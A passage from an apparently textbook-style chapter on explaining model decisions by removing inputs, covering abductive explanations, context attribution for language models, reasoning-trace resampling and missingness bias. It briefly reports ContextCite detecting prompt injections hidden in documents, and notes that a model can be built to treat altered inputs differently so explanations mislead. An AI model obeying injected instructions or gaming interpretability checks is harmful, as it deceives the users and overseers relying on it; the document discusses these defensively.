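A strict proof has to cover every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a husband who is not married. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues argue that this makes explanations longer than necessary, because some conditions only exclude impossible combinations. They propose extracting rules from the training data, such as "if someone is a husband, he is married", and having the solver ignore any input that breaks one.

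On the census data, this cut the average size of the smallest explanation from 5.0 features to 2.8 for boosted trees and from 7.5 to 3.0 for binarised networks. It also made far more anchors pass the exact test:

| Explanations without a counterexample, % | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, all inputs | 24.0 | 13.9 | 6.6 |
| Anchors, inputs that obey the rules | 73.9 | 73.0 | 70.1 |
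| SHAP, all inputs | 49.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| SHAP, inputs that obey the rules | 91.7 | 93.8 | 95.0 |

Many of the earlier counterexamples were therefore unrealistic, but more than a quarter of anchors still failed. The researchers turned SHAP's scores into a set by keeping every feature that counted towards the decision. A larger set is more likely to be sufficient, so SHAP's higher figures do not make it a better source of sufficient sets.

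The result depends on the rules being true. The method extracted about 2,000 rules per dataset, and on average each held for about 99% of the test rows. With so many rules, a new person could easily break at least one, so the solver may be ignoring some real inputs.

Background rules can also lead to explanations that contain features the decision does not use. Two of the twenty past applicants have no missed payments but neither a steady income nor a home. If they were missing from the lender's data, the method could extract the rule "anyone with no missed payments has a steady income or a home". "No missed payments" would then be a valid abductive explanation for an approval, just as conditional removal can credit a feature that the model does not use.

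Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues give a more extreme case. A model outputs 1 if at least two of three features are present, and an input has the first two but not the third. If the background rules say that any input without the third feature has the other two, the absence of the third is enough to explain the output, even though a missing feature counts against an output of 1. The researchers therefore identify the background rules that each explanation relies on, so that a person can check those rules.

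## Removing passages from a language model's input

Analysts cannot prove exactly why a large language model gave an answer, so they explain the answer by running the model again with parts of the input removed. They usually want to know which sentences in a long input, such as an article or a set of retrieved documents, led the model to write a particular statement.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A single token is rarely informative and a long input has thousands of them, so analysts usually remove sentences or whole documents. Scores for single tokens can also follow patterns unrelated to content. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two text classifiers (not text generators) on 20-token sequences with random labels, so neither the tokens nor their positions carried information about the labels. LIME,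 a version of SHAP and four gradient methods still favoured certain positions and tokens more than chance could explain. Some of this may come from the classifiers, because training on random labels can leave a model with an arbitrary preference, which an accurate explanation would show.

The output is also harder to compare than a class probability, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. The standard solution is to fix the original answer R and compute its probability with only part of the input. If R consists of the tokens r₁, …, r_T, Q is the question and S is the set of kept passages, then

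p(R | S, Q) = p(r₁ | S, Q) · p(r₂ | S, Q, r₁) · … · p(r_T | S, Q, r₁, …, r_(T−1)).

One run of the model on the shortened input followed by R gives the probability of every token in R, so the model doesn't have to generate any new text. The product of these probabilities is tiny for long answers (100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.00003), so u(S) is usually its logarithm or log-odds. Each new subset S requires another run.

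Deleting a passage moves everything after it to an earlier position, and can make the remaining sentences ungrammatical or change their meaning. Suppose a text says where John lives, then where Charlie lives, and ends with "He sometimes visits San Francisco." "He" refers to Charlie, but if the second sentence is deleted, "he" refers to John. Replacing the deleted passage with a placeholder of the same length would keep the later text in position, but the model may have seen few such placeholders in training.

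### How ContextCite works

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME to generated text:

1. Split the context into d sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random subset of them. Each source stays with probability one half.
3. Compute the probability p of the original answer, or of one statement in it, given what is left.
4. Convert p to log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
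5. Repeat the deletion and scoring steps n times, then fit a linear model with the lasso. It minimises Σ (log-odds − b − Σ wᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|, where the inner sum runs over the kept sources.
6. Rank the sources by their weights wᵢ.

In one example, Llama-3-70B named Steven Wilson as an artist who had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The sentence with the album's release date had a weight of 7.96, and the one that listed King Crimson among his collaborators had a weight of 5.17. By the linear model's estimate, including the release-date sentence multiplies the odds that Llama-3-70B makes the statement by almost 2,900.

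Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all subsets equally, so without the lasso penalty and with enough samples, its scores would be the Banzhaf values of the log-odds.

The method can need fewer runs than there are sources, because most statements depend on only a few sentences. Under suitable conditions, the number of runs needed grows with k · log(d), where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number of sources. For a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough to find the two important sentences among 98. Explaining an answer this way takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it, but the runs can happen in parallel, and the same set of deletions can be used to explain every statement in the answer.

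ContextCite is limited because it keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it scores a later statement. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may depend on no source, because the first already contains the birth year. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to earlier turns, then tracing those turns to their sources. For one model, this raised the share of true sources that ContextCite found from 41.6% to 85.7%.

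### Tests on questions and summaries

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about Wikipedia articles, with 166 sentences per article on average. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents, with 42 sentences on average. CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarise, with an average of 32 sentences. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini generated the responses.

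The researchers measured how far the answer's log-probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences. They also checked whether the summed scores of the kept sentences correctly ranked the effects of new random deletions. They compared ContextCite, using 32 to 256 deletions, with leave-one-out scores, attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning.

With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods throughout. It can't beat leave-one-out when only one sentence is removed, since leave-one-out tries removing each sentence and picks the one that causes the largest drop. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama but poorly on Phi. In a separate comparison, ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few deletions. Its scores for single words predicted the effects of deletions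 less well than its scores for sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other.

ContextCite can also detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to take over the model's answer. It ranked the injected text first in more than 95% of successful attacks, although some of the test sets had only about 20 cases. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about the town of Tupper Lake, and ContextCite pointed to a sentence about a protester's self-immolation instead of the injected text. The model still refused after the researchers removed the injected text, so the sentence about self-immolation was probably the real reason for the refusal.

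### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose two retrieved documents, A and B, both give 1987 as the year a bridge opened. Someone asks a model for the year, and it answers "1987". The made-up numbers below show what happens when we remove the documents.

| Documents kept | Probability of "1987" | Log-odds | Log-odds by the best linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
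| B only | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Removing either document alone changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out score of zero, even though removing both changes the answer. The linear fit gives each document a score of 2.2, half of the total effect, so it shows that both matter. But it predicts that removing one lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.75, when the probability actually stays at 0.9.

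More copies make this worse. With ten, each copy's weight in the linear fit falls to 0.009. Random deletion removes all ten in only one of 1,024 subsets, so a sample of 32 subsets has about a 3% chance of including one that does. If it doesn't include one, the probability never changes and all ten documents score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that the linear model may fail when many sources contain the same information, and suggest testing it on a few held-out deletions. That wouldn't help here, because those deletions would almost never remove all ten copies either.

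Trying every subset is possible for a handful of documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley-style scores for retrieved documents, but only for small numbers of them. It assumes that the documents are independent, which it calls unrealistic, since documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap.

Repeated facts are common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as the evidence. For each model, they then took questions it had answered correctly and masked either the marked location or every location where they had found the fact.

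| Model | Questions | Still correct with the marked location masked, % | Still correct with all known copies masked, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2 | 31.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 25 | 76.0 | 20.0 |

The samples are small, but the difference is large for every model. Someone who masked only the marked location would wrongly conclude that most of these answers didn't depend on the document. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered about half of the questions with every known copy removed, perhaps because it had learned the answers in training, could infer them from other figures, or used copies the researchers had missed.

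Masking all copies of a fact shows whether the answer depends on it, but not which copy the model used. Yuan and colleagues point out that if passages A and B both contain the fact, no combination of maskings can identify the one the model used. The analyst also has to find the copies before masking them. Masking the copies found by an automatic search produced 78% of the extra effect of masking every annotated copy.

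### Facts the model already knows

A passage can also repeat information the model learned in training. If the model learned that the bridge opened in 1987, it may give the same answer with both documents removed. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had the same information from another source.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, controlled this knowledge by training language models further on a set of cybersecurity texts. They wrote a benchmark of 1,987 questions, each with three passages from the training texts and three containing new material. They then compared how four methods, including ContextCite, ranked the passages before and after the extra training, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap was 0.36 to 0.43, compared with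 an average of about 0.33 for two random orderings of six passages.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods are unfaithful when the model already learned a passage's content in training, because a passage that supports the answer should score highly either way. Cohen-Wang and colleagues would not call a low score an error here, because ContextCite is meant to identify the passages that caused a statement, and a passage the model didn't rely on should score low. The two groups disagree about whether an explanation should identify causes or supporting evidence. A user who wants to check whether an answer is true needs supporting evidence, which removal may not find.

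Running the model once with no context shows whether it can answer from memory. But when Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to label each passage as new or already known, the labels were unreliable.

### Interactions among hundreds of inputs

One score per feature can't express that two documents are interchangeable, just as it couldn't express that "not" counts only together with "bad" in a review. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, therefore look for groups of features as well. They write u as a sum over all groups T of features:

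u(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T),

where F(T) measures the strength of the interaction within T. This is a Fourier transform for set functions. For the two documents, F is 1.1 for the empty group and −1.1 for A, for B and for the pair. The linear fit in the table leaves out the pair, which is why it misses every value by exactly 1.1.

A set of 100 sentences contains about 75 million groups of five, too many to test one by one. SPEX assumes that only a few groups have a large F(T) and that these groups are small. It chooses which sentences to delete using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over a noisy line. Each important group leaves a distinctive pattern of plus and minus signs across the model's outputs, and a decoder can identify the group's members from that pattern. The number of runs is about 3 · 2⁸ · 5 · log(n) for n features, so 1,000 features need 1.5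 times as many runs as 100.

This still takes about 20,000 runs for 100 features, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who developed a method in *ProxySPEX* that needs about a tenth as many. They noticed that strong interactions usually contain other strong ones. If three words matter as a group, pairs of them tend to matter too. Boosted decision trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits trees to the model's outputs on random deletions, then extracts the interactions from the trees.

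| Method | Model runs for 100 sentences | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 101 | one score per sentence |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | one score per sentence |
| ProxySPEX | 1,300 to 5,300 | scores for sentences and groups |
| SPEX | about 20,000 | scores for sentences and groups |
| Every subset | about 10³⁰ | all interactions, exactly |

The ProxySPEX row uses Butler and colleagues' budgets of 2 to 8 times n · log₂(n). They tested the method on film reviews and reading-comprehension passages of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs on new deletions about 15% to 25% better than a lasso fit like ContextCite's. The lasso stopped improving with more runs because a linear model cannot represent interactions. SPEX often did no better than the lasso with these budgets.

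ProxySPEX kept nearly all of its accuracy on two of the tasks with about 200 interaction terms. That is a small fraction of all possible groups, but far too many for a person to read. The list is more useful as input to a further calculation, such as finding the set of sentences whose joint removal would change the output most.

Kang and colleagues also report that on HotpotQA, the interactions SPEX found matched the sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this evidence because the annotations list the necessary sentences without recording which ones work together. A match can therefore confirm that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that it combined them correctly.

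### Faster leave-one-out scores

Leave-one-out needs a run for every source, so it is slow for long articles such as the longest in the TyDi QA sample, which has 872 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) saves time by first removing whole groups of sources, then scoring individual sources only in the most influential groups. For 100 sentences split evenly into ten paragraphs, scoring the paragraphs and then the sentences of the top two would take 31 runs instead of 101. AttriBoT can also use a smaller language model for some of the scoring. Both shortcuts are faster but less accurate.

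Removing a whole paragraph works like using a larger occlusion patch. It reveals the effect of a fact repeated within that paragraph, but not of a fact repeated in another paragraph, because the other copy remains in the input. In that case, the search discards both copies.

To explain a new answer, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) estimates scores from the model's attention weights instead of removing passages. This takes less time than a single run of the model. When the researchers used the scores to shorten HotpotQA contexts, the model's answers improved more than they did with scores from a regression on 32 deletions. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it can't explain a model that is available only through a commercial service.

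### Replacing sentences in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each sentence becomes part of the input for the next, so an analyst can ask how much a given sentence affects the final answer. Deleting only that sentence is a misleading test, because later sentences that the model wrote in response to it remain.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead have the model rewrite everything from that point on:

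1. Keep the reasoning before sentence S and let the model continue 100 times. Each time it writes some sentence T in place of S, then carries on to an answer.
2. Keep S as well and let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the continuations without S, discard those in which T means much the same as S.
4. Measure how far apart the two distributions of answers are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the sentence's counterfactual importance.

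Replacing a sentence with one the model might have written at that point resembles conditional removal. It keeps the input natural but takes a lot of computation. The average chain of thought in the study had 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations at each sentence would require about 14,000 for one chain.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, using one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that carried out calculations. Calculations ranked as most important under an older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces an immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues argue that this ranking is misleading because an earlier plan may have already determined that the calculation would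 follow.

In one problem, the model had to count the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666. It first multiplied five digits by four, which led towards an answer of 20. This is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point, because it had not yet done the conversion.

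Bogdan and colleagues call such influential sentences "thought anchors", but they are unrelated to anchor rules, which preserve a prediction. Replacing a thought anchor changes the distribution of answers, so its score is closer to an occlusion score. Like occlusion, the method handles redundancy poorly. If the model would introduce the decimal conversion a few sentences later anyway, replacing the thirteenth sentence would have little effect. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not fully deal with overdetermination. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), uses repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is to removal.

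They also tried blocking later tokens from attending to a sentence, which removes its direct influence without rewriting the text. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some of this disagreement is expected, because resampling also measures indirect effects.

### When only the text is available

ContextCite and leave-one-out, as described here, need the probability of each token in a fixed answer, which not every commercial service provides. One alternative is to generate an answer many times for each deletion and count how often it matches the original. With 25 repetitions, the estimate of a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1, and 32 deletions would take 800 runs. The estimated log-odds are also undefined if the original answer appears in all 25 repetitions or in none.

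A model rarely repeats a longer answer word for word, so the analyst has to measure how similar two answers are. Kang and colleagues mention comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. But two sentences that differ only in a date can have very similar embeddings, even if the user asked for the date.

Yuan and colleagues' masking test checks only whether the final answer is still correct, so it needs the model's text output but not its token probabilities. It can't detect a passage that raises the probability of an answer from 0.6 to 0.99, because the model would usually give that answer without the passage. Resampling a chain of thought doesn't need token probabilities either, but the analyst must be able to read the reasoning and restart it from any sentence, so the method can't be used with services that hide the reasoning.

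## Errors caused by inputs the model never saw in training

The model processes a photograph with a grey square on it as it would any other picture, so part of the change in its output may come from the square itself rather than from the loss of what it covered. Researchers call that part missingness bias.

The loan example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the lender's database stores −1 in any blank field, and an analyst uses −1 to stand in for a removed feature. If the analyst keeps only the payment record, the applicant's score becomes 0.1 + 0.6 · (−1) + 0.2 = −0.3, which is not a valid probability. Removing only the payment record lowers her score from 0.9 to 0.5, twice the drop from replacing it with 0. The formula was not designed for inputs of −1, so these drops reveal little about her finances.

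The fault is obvious in a three-term formula, but a neural network usually returns an ordinary-looking probability for an unfamiliar input, so the analyst cannot detect the fault from the output.

### Photographs that became crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the bias on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed patches either at random, most salient first, or least salient first. They compared two networks of similar size, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-S.

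A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image, so it needs a value for every pixel, and the researchers blacked out the patches they removed. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. The researchers could therefore drop the removed patches' tokens without replacing them or changing the others.

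When parts of a picture of a flatworm were blacked out, ResNet-50 changed its label to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. These labels reasonably describe the pattern of black squares, but not the flatworm. The transformer kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

Across the whole sample, blacking out a random half of each photograph also concentrated ResNet-50's predictions in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's predictions stayed spread over all the classes. ResNet-50's labels changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new labels were unrelated in meaning to the old ones.

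Replacing the removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel did little better. Blurring, which keeps some of the information, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

The comparison changes both the network and the way patches are removed. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues also blacked out patches for the transformer. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, though more than when its tokens were dropped. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer itself, not from dropping tokens instead of blacking out patches.

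The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight replacement colours, using 1,000 altered pictures for each explanation, and compared the highest-scoring patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would, so an analyst who chose green instead of black would have highlighted largely different parts of the same picture. The transformer's explanations always agreed because dropping tokens involves no colour. Dropping tokens therefore removes one arbitrary choice, but the agreement doesn't show that the explanations are right.

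### Columns that never occur together

In tabular data, marginal removal can create impossible combinations of feature values. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. If an analyst shuffles the pregnancy column to measure its importance, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women, so it has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

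Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data where they knew the right answer. They drew ten features between 0 and 1 and computed the outcome as

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0 · x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

In one version all the features were independent, and in another x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. For each version, 50 datasets of 2,000 rows were generated. A random forest, a small neural network and a linear regression were trained on each dataset, and the features were ranked by permutation. With independent features, all three models gave the correct order, in which x₁ to x₅ tie. When x₁ and x₂ were correlated, the forest and the neural network ranked them above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is larger. The linear regression still gave the correct order.

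A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ is strongly correlated with it, so the training data lie along the diagonal of a square and two corners are nearly empty. Shuffling x₂ spreads the points over the whole square. In the corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, a decision tree has almost no data to average, so it uses outcomes from the region where both are high or the region where both are low, depending on where it split. The forest's output in that corner therefore depends on x₂, and x₂ appears important. Neural networks trained on such data disagree widely with each other in the empty corners, which can also inflate the importance scores.

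The score for x₂ correctly reflects the forest, which does depend on x₂ in that corner, but this dependence affects hardly any real cases.

The problem arises only when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. It doesn't affect a linear regression, because its slope is the same everywhere. It also doesn't arise in the loan example, because the twenty past applicants include all eight combinations of the three features, so shuffling the columns cannot produce a new one.

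On real data, the choice of method can affect which features an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by ordinary permutation, but quite low when they retrained the forest after shuffling the temperature values. An analyst choosing features by the first ranking might have kept temperature instead of the year.

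Retraining, and drawing replacement values that fit the other columns, both avoid the empty corners. But they lower the scores of correlated features, because another column can supply much of the same information. For a linear model, a column's importance becomes proportional to its squared coefficient times the variance that the other columns don't explain. In the simulation, x₁ therefore gets about a fifth of the importance of x₃, which has the same coefficient, and ranks below x₇, whose coefficient is half as large. These scores measure what a column adds to the others. To find out what x₁ and x₂ contribute together, Hooker and Mentch suggest removing both and retraining. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), a revised version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou repeat the warning and note that permutation remains popular because it is fast and needs only the trained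 model.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose a way to shuffle a column without creating impossible rows such as retired children:

1. Convert every column to normal scores, so that each value is represented by its rank on a bell curve.
2. Predict the chosen column from the others and take the residuals, the parts that the prediction misses.
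3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the column's original units.

The conversion keeps every new value within the range of the data, whereas shuffling residuals without it can still push values outside their possible range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the table, meaning that the columns are jointly normal after the first step. Many tables won't meet this condition, especially those with yes-or-no columns.

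They also claim that every non-trivial permutation-based importance measure, including SHAP, suffers from extrapolation. This is too broad for SHAP, because the problem arises with marginal removal but not with well-estimated conditional removal.

### Questions reduced to one word

A model can also keep its prediction when almost none of the input is left. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, recomputing the importance of the remaining words each time, as long as the prediction stayed the same. Given a short paragraph and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", one model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. When only the word "did" remained of the question, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

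They applied the procedure to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). They then took 200 examples from each task that the model had answered correctly and gave them to people in full or shortened form. The last two columns come from repeating the experiment after the remedy described below.

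| Task | Words left | Human score, full text | Human score, shortened text | Words left after the remedy | Human score, shortened text, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 5.0 | 51.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 2.9 | 51.9 |
| SNLI, follows | 1.5 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 2.2 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 1.5 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 2.2 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 1.5 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 2.2 | 63.9 |

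The SQuAD scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers. People did much worse on most of the shortened texts. When asked to choose between these texts and texts with the same number of randomly kept words, they showed little preference on most tasks.

Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence. The models never learned to assign low confidence to nonsense, so their confidence on a fragment is a poor measure of how much evidence it contains. Some of the results may have another explanation. The SQuAD model still had the whole paragraph, and it may have picked the most likely-looking answer while making little use of the question. If so, deleting the question would correctly show that the model relies little on it, but it would still be wrong to conclude that "did" was the reason for the answer.

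One case supports this second explanation. A paragraph described where two football teams had practised, and the question asked about the Broncos. The first word removed from the question was "Broncos", and the model's confidence stayed near 0.9 even though the question no longer identified a team. A low score for "Broncos" would be correct here, because the fault is in the model rather than in the score.

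The behaviour also appeared in a second network. When Feng and colleagues gave it 150 shortened SNLI examples, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among three labels. Both networks were small by current standards, so the figures may not apply to today's language models.

The remedy was to train the models further, rewarding them for correct predictions on full texts and for uncertainty on the shortened ones. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed, and the procedure could no longer remove as many words. It now shortened the question about Tesla to "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened texts did not limit the procedure in this way.

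### Measuring drift towards one class

To put a number on missingness bias, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compare how often the model predicts each class before and after random removal. If qₖ is the share of full inputs that the model puts in class k, and pₖ is the share after removal, the bias is

Σ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of shares. It is zero if the shares don't change.

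The lender's model approves 12 of the 20 past applicants, or 60%. Suppose we remove each feature of each applicant with probability one half, and draw one replacement value whenever the replacement rule is random.

| Removal rule | Approved after removal, % | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 40.0 | 0.081 |
| Marginal removal | 67.5 | 0.012 |
| Conditional removal | 60.0 | 0 |

Replacing features with zeros pushes the decisions towards refusal because a zero means an irregular income or a rented home. Marginal removal pushes them slightly towards approval because it mixes the incomes and homes of different people, so more of the altered applicants have a regular income, an owned home or both. Conditional removal keeps the distribution of real applicants, so the shares of approvals and refusals stay the same.

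The measure does not reflect whether individual predictions make sense. A model that made random predictions whenever a feature was missing would score zero if it predicted each class in the right proportion.

### Calibrating the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction called MCal, which leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only its outputs. If z is the list of raw class scores for an altered input, MCal replaces it with

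Wz + b,

where W is a grid of m² numbers, b is a list of m numbers, and m is the number of classes. For each training example, the analyst runs the model on the full input and on a version with random features removed. The procedure then chooses W and b so that the corrected output on the altered version predicts the model's original class as well as possible. No local optimum can trap the search, because the objective is convex. Every fit took under five seconds in the tests that varied the number of training examples.

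This is close to training a surrogate, the second model that estimates conditional removal. But MCal receives only the original model's outputs, not the remaining features, so it can't recover information the model has lost. For instance, it can shift all the scores away from "healthy" if black patches tend to push scans toward "healthy". Because the drift grows as more features are removed, Sridhar and colleagues fit a separate correction for each share of removed features, such as 10% or 20%.

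The experiments used a vision transformer on scans and other medical images, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on medical exam questions, and boosted trees on tabular medical data. The table gives the bias that remained for one image dataset and one tabular dataset, except in the retraining row, which gives the range over all three datasets of each kind.

| Treatment | Images | Table |
|---|---|---|
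| None | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Different fill-in | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| The model's own way of handling missing parts | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Temperature scaling, which adjusts only confidence | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| MCal | 0.0088 | 0.00002 |
| Retraining with missing parts | 0.0007–0.027 | 0.0056–0.0066 |

MCal removed about 95% of the bias on the images and nearly all of it on the table. It also improved accuracy on altered inputs, so it did more than match the class shares. However, much of its success depends on the separate corrections. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all shares usually does worse than retraining. (The fill-in figure for the table is hard to interpret, because they describe replacing missing values with the mean both there and for the untreated model.)

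Having the transformer ignore the removed patches, as Jain and colleagues recommend, reduced the bias on these images only from 0.170 to 0.150. The difference from the earlier results may be due to the data. The photographs in ImageNet are varied and fall into many classes, while medical scans look alike and one of the few classes may be "healthy", an easy default for the model to predict. But Sridhar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the variety of the data and the type of model.

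### How to check a model for missingness bias

An analyst can run the following checks before relying on an explanation:

1. **Blank the whole input.** The output should be close to the model's average output. With all three features set to zero, the loan model gives 0.1, compared with an average of 0.56. SHAP scores add up to the difference between the full output and the blank one, so any error in the blank output ends up in the scores.
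2. **Try several stand-ins that differ in kind.** For images, these could be a flat colour, a blur and a patch from another photograph. For text, they could be deletion, a placeholder and likely alternative words.
3. **Look for drift.** Remove a tenth, a quarter and half of the features at random from a few hundred inputs, and count the predictions in each class.
4. **Remove parts that probably don't matter,** such as a strip of empty sky. If the label changes wherever the patch goes, the patch is the likely cause.
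5. **Compare the rankings.** Compute the explanation with each stand-in and count how many of the top features agree. Chance alone gives some agreement. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two.

For tabular data, it also helps to count the altered rows that break a known rule, for example by putting a retirement date before a birth date.

Drift may be a fair response to what is left of the input, as when a black patch covers the tumour in a brain scan and the prediction changes to "healthy". Sridhar and colleagues addressed this by mostly keeping patches away from the centre of the scan, where tumours usually appear, and the drift persisted. Feature rankings that agree across stand-ins can also mislead, because black, white and grey squares all have the same hard edges. If the rankings disagree, the analyst should report only the features that rank highly with every reasonable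 stand-in.

Sridhar and colleagues also warn that a developer can make explanations of a model misleading by designing the model to treat altered inputs differently from real ones.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Cost | What the explanation then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fill-ins | A second model to generate them, and often several runs for each subset | The original model, combined with the generator's guesses |
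| Training with missing parts | Full retraining, about 20 hours on four graphics processors for ResNet-50 | A new model |
| Dropping tokens | No training, but access to the inside of a transformer | The original model, run on fewer patches |
| Calibration | Raw class scores for many pairs of full and altered inputs | The original model with a correction added |

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that explanations should use altered inputs of a kind the model saw in training, whereas earlier tests on text usually deleted words or used a fixed replacement. Researchers can try to meet this requirement by filling in the removed parts so that the input resembles the training data, or by training the model on inputs with missing parts.

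Filled-in images need to be checked individually. When Wang and Lu removed visual cues from photographs, they discarded any pair of original and edited photographs in which the cue was still visible, other parts of the scene had changed, or the editing had left obvious marks. They could swap the background without changing the main object in two of their datasets because those pictures, unlike ordinary photographs, were made by combining separate objects and backgrounds.

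Dropping tokens is the simplest choice for a vision transformer, but it can only remove whole patches, so removing an irregular region means dropping every patch it touches. Searches that gradually fade parts of an image can't use it, since a token is either present or absent. For tabular data, a model's built-in support for missing values can make the bias worse, as it did for the boosted trees that Sridhar and colleagues tested.

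Calibration is useful when an analyst cannot retrain the model, but it needs raw scores for each class, which some commercial services don't provide. With 1,000 classes, W and b contain about a million numbers, so the correction can overfit unless the analyst simplifies it or collects many examples.

Retraining works well for convolutional networks. After Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches missing at random, many more patches could be removed before its predictions changed. The same training made little difference to the transformer. But the retrained network is a different model, so explanations of it apply to the decisions people receive only if it replaces the original in use.

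## Testing explanations by deleting features

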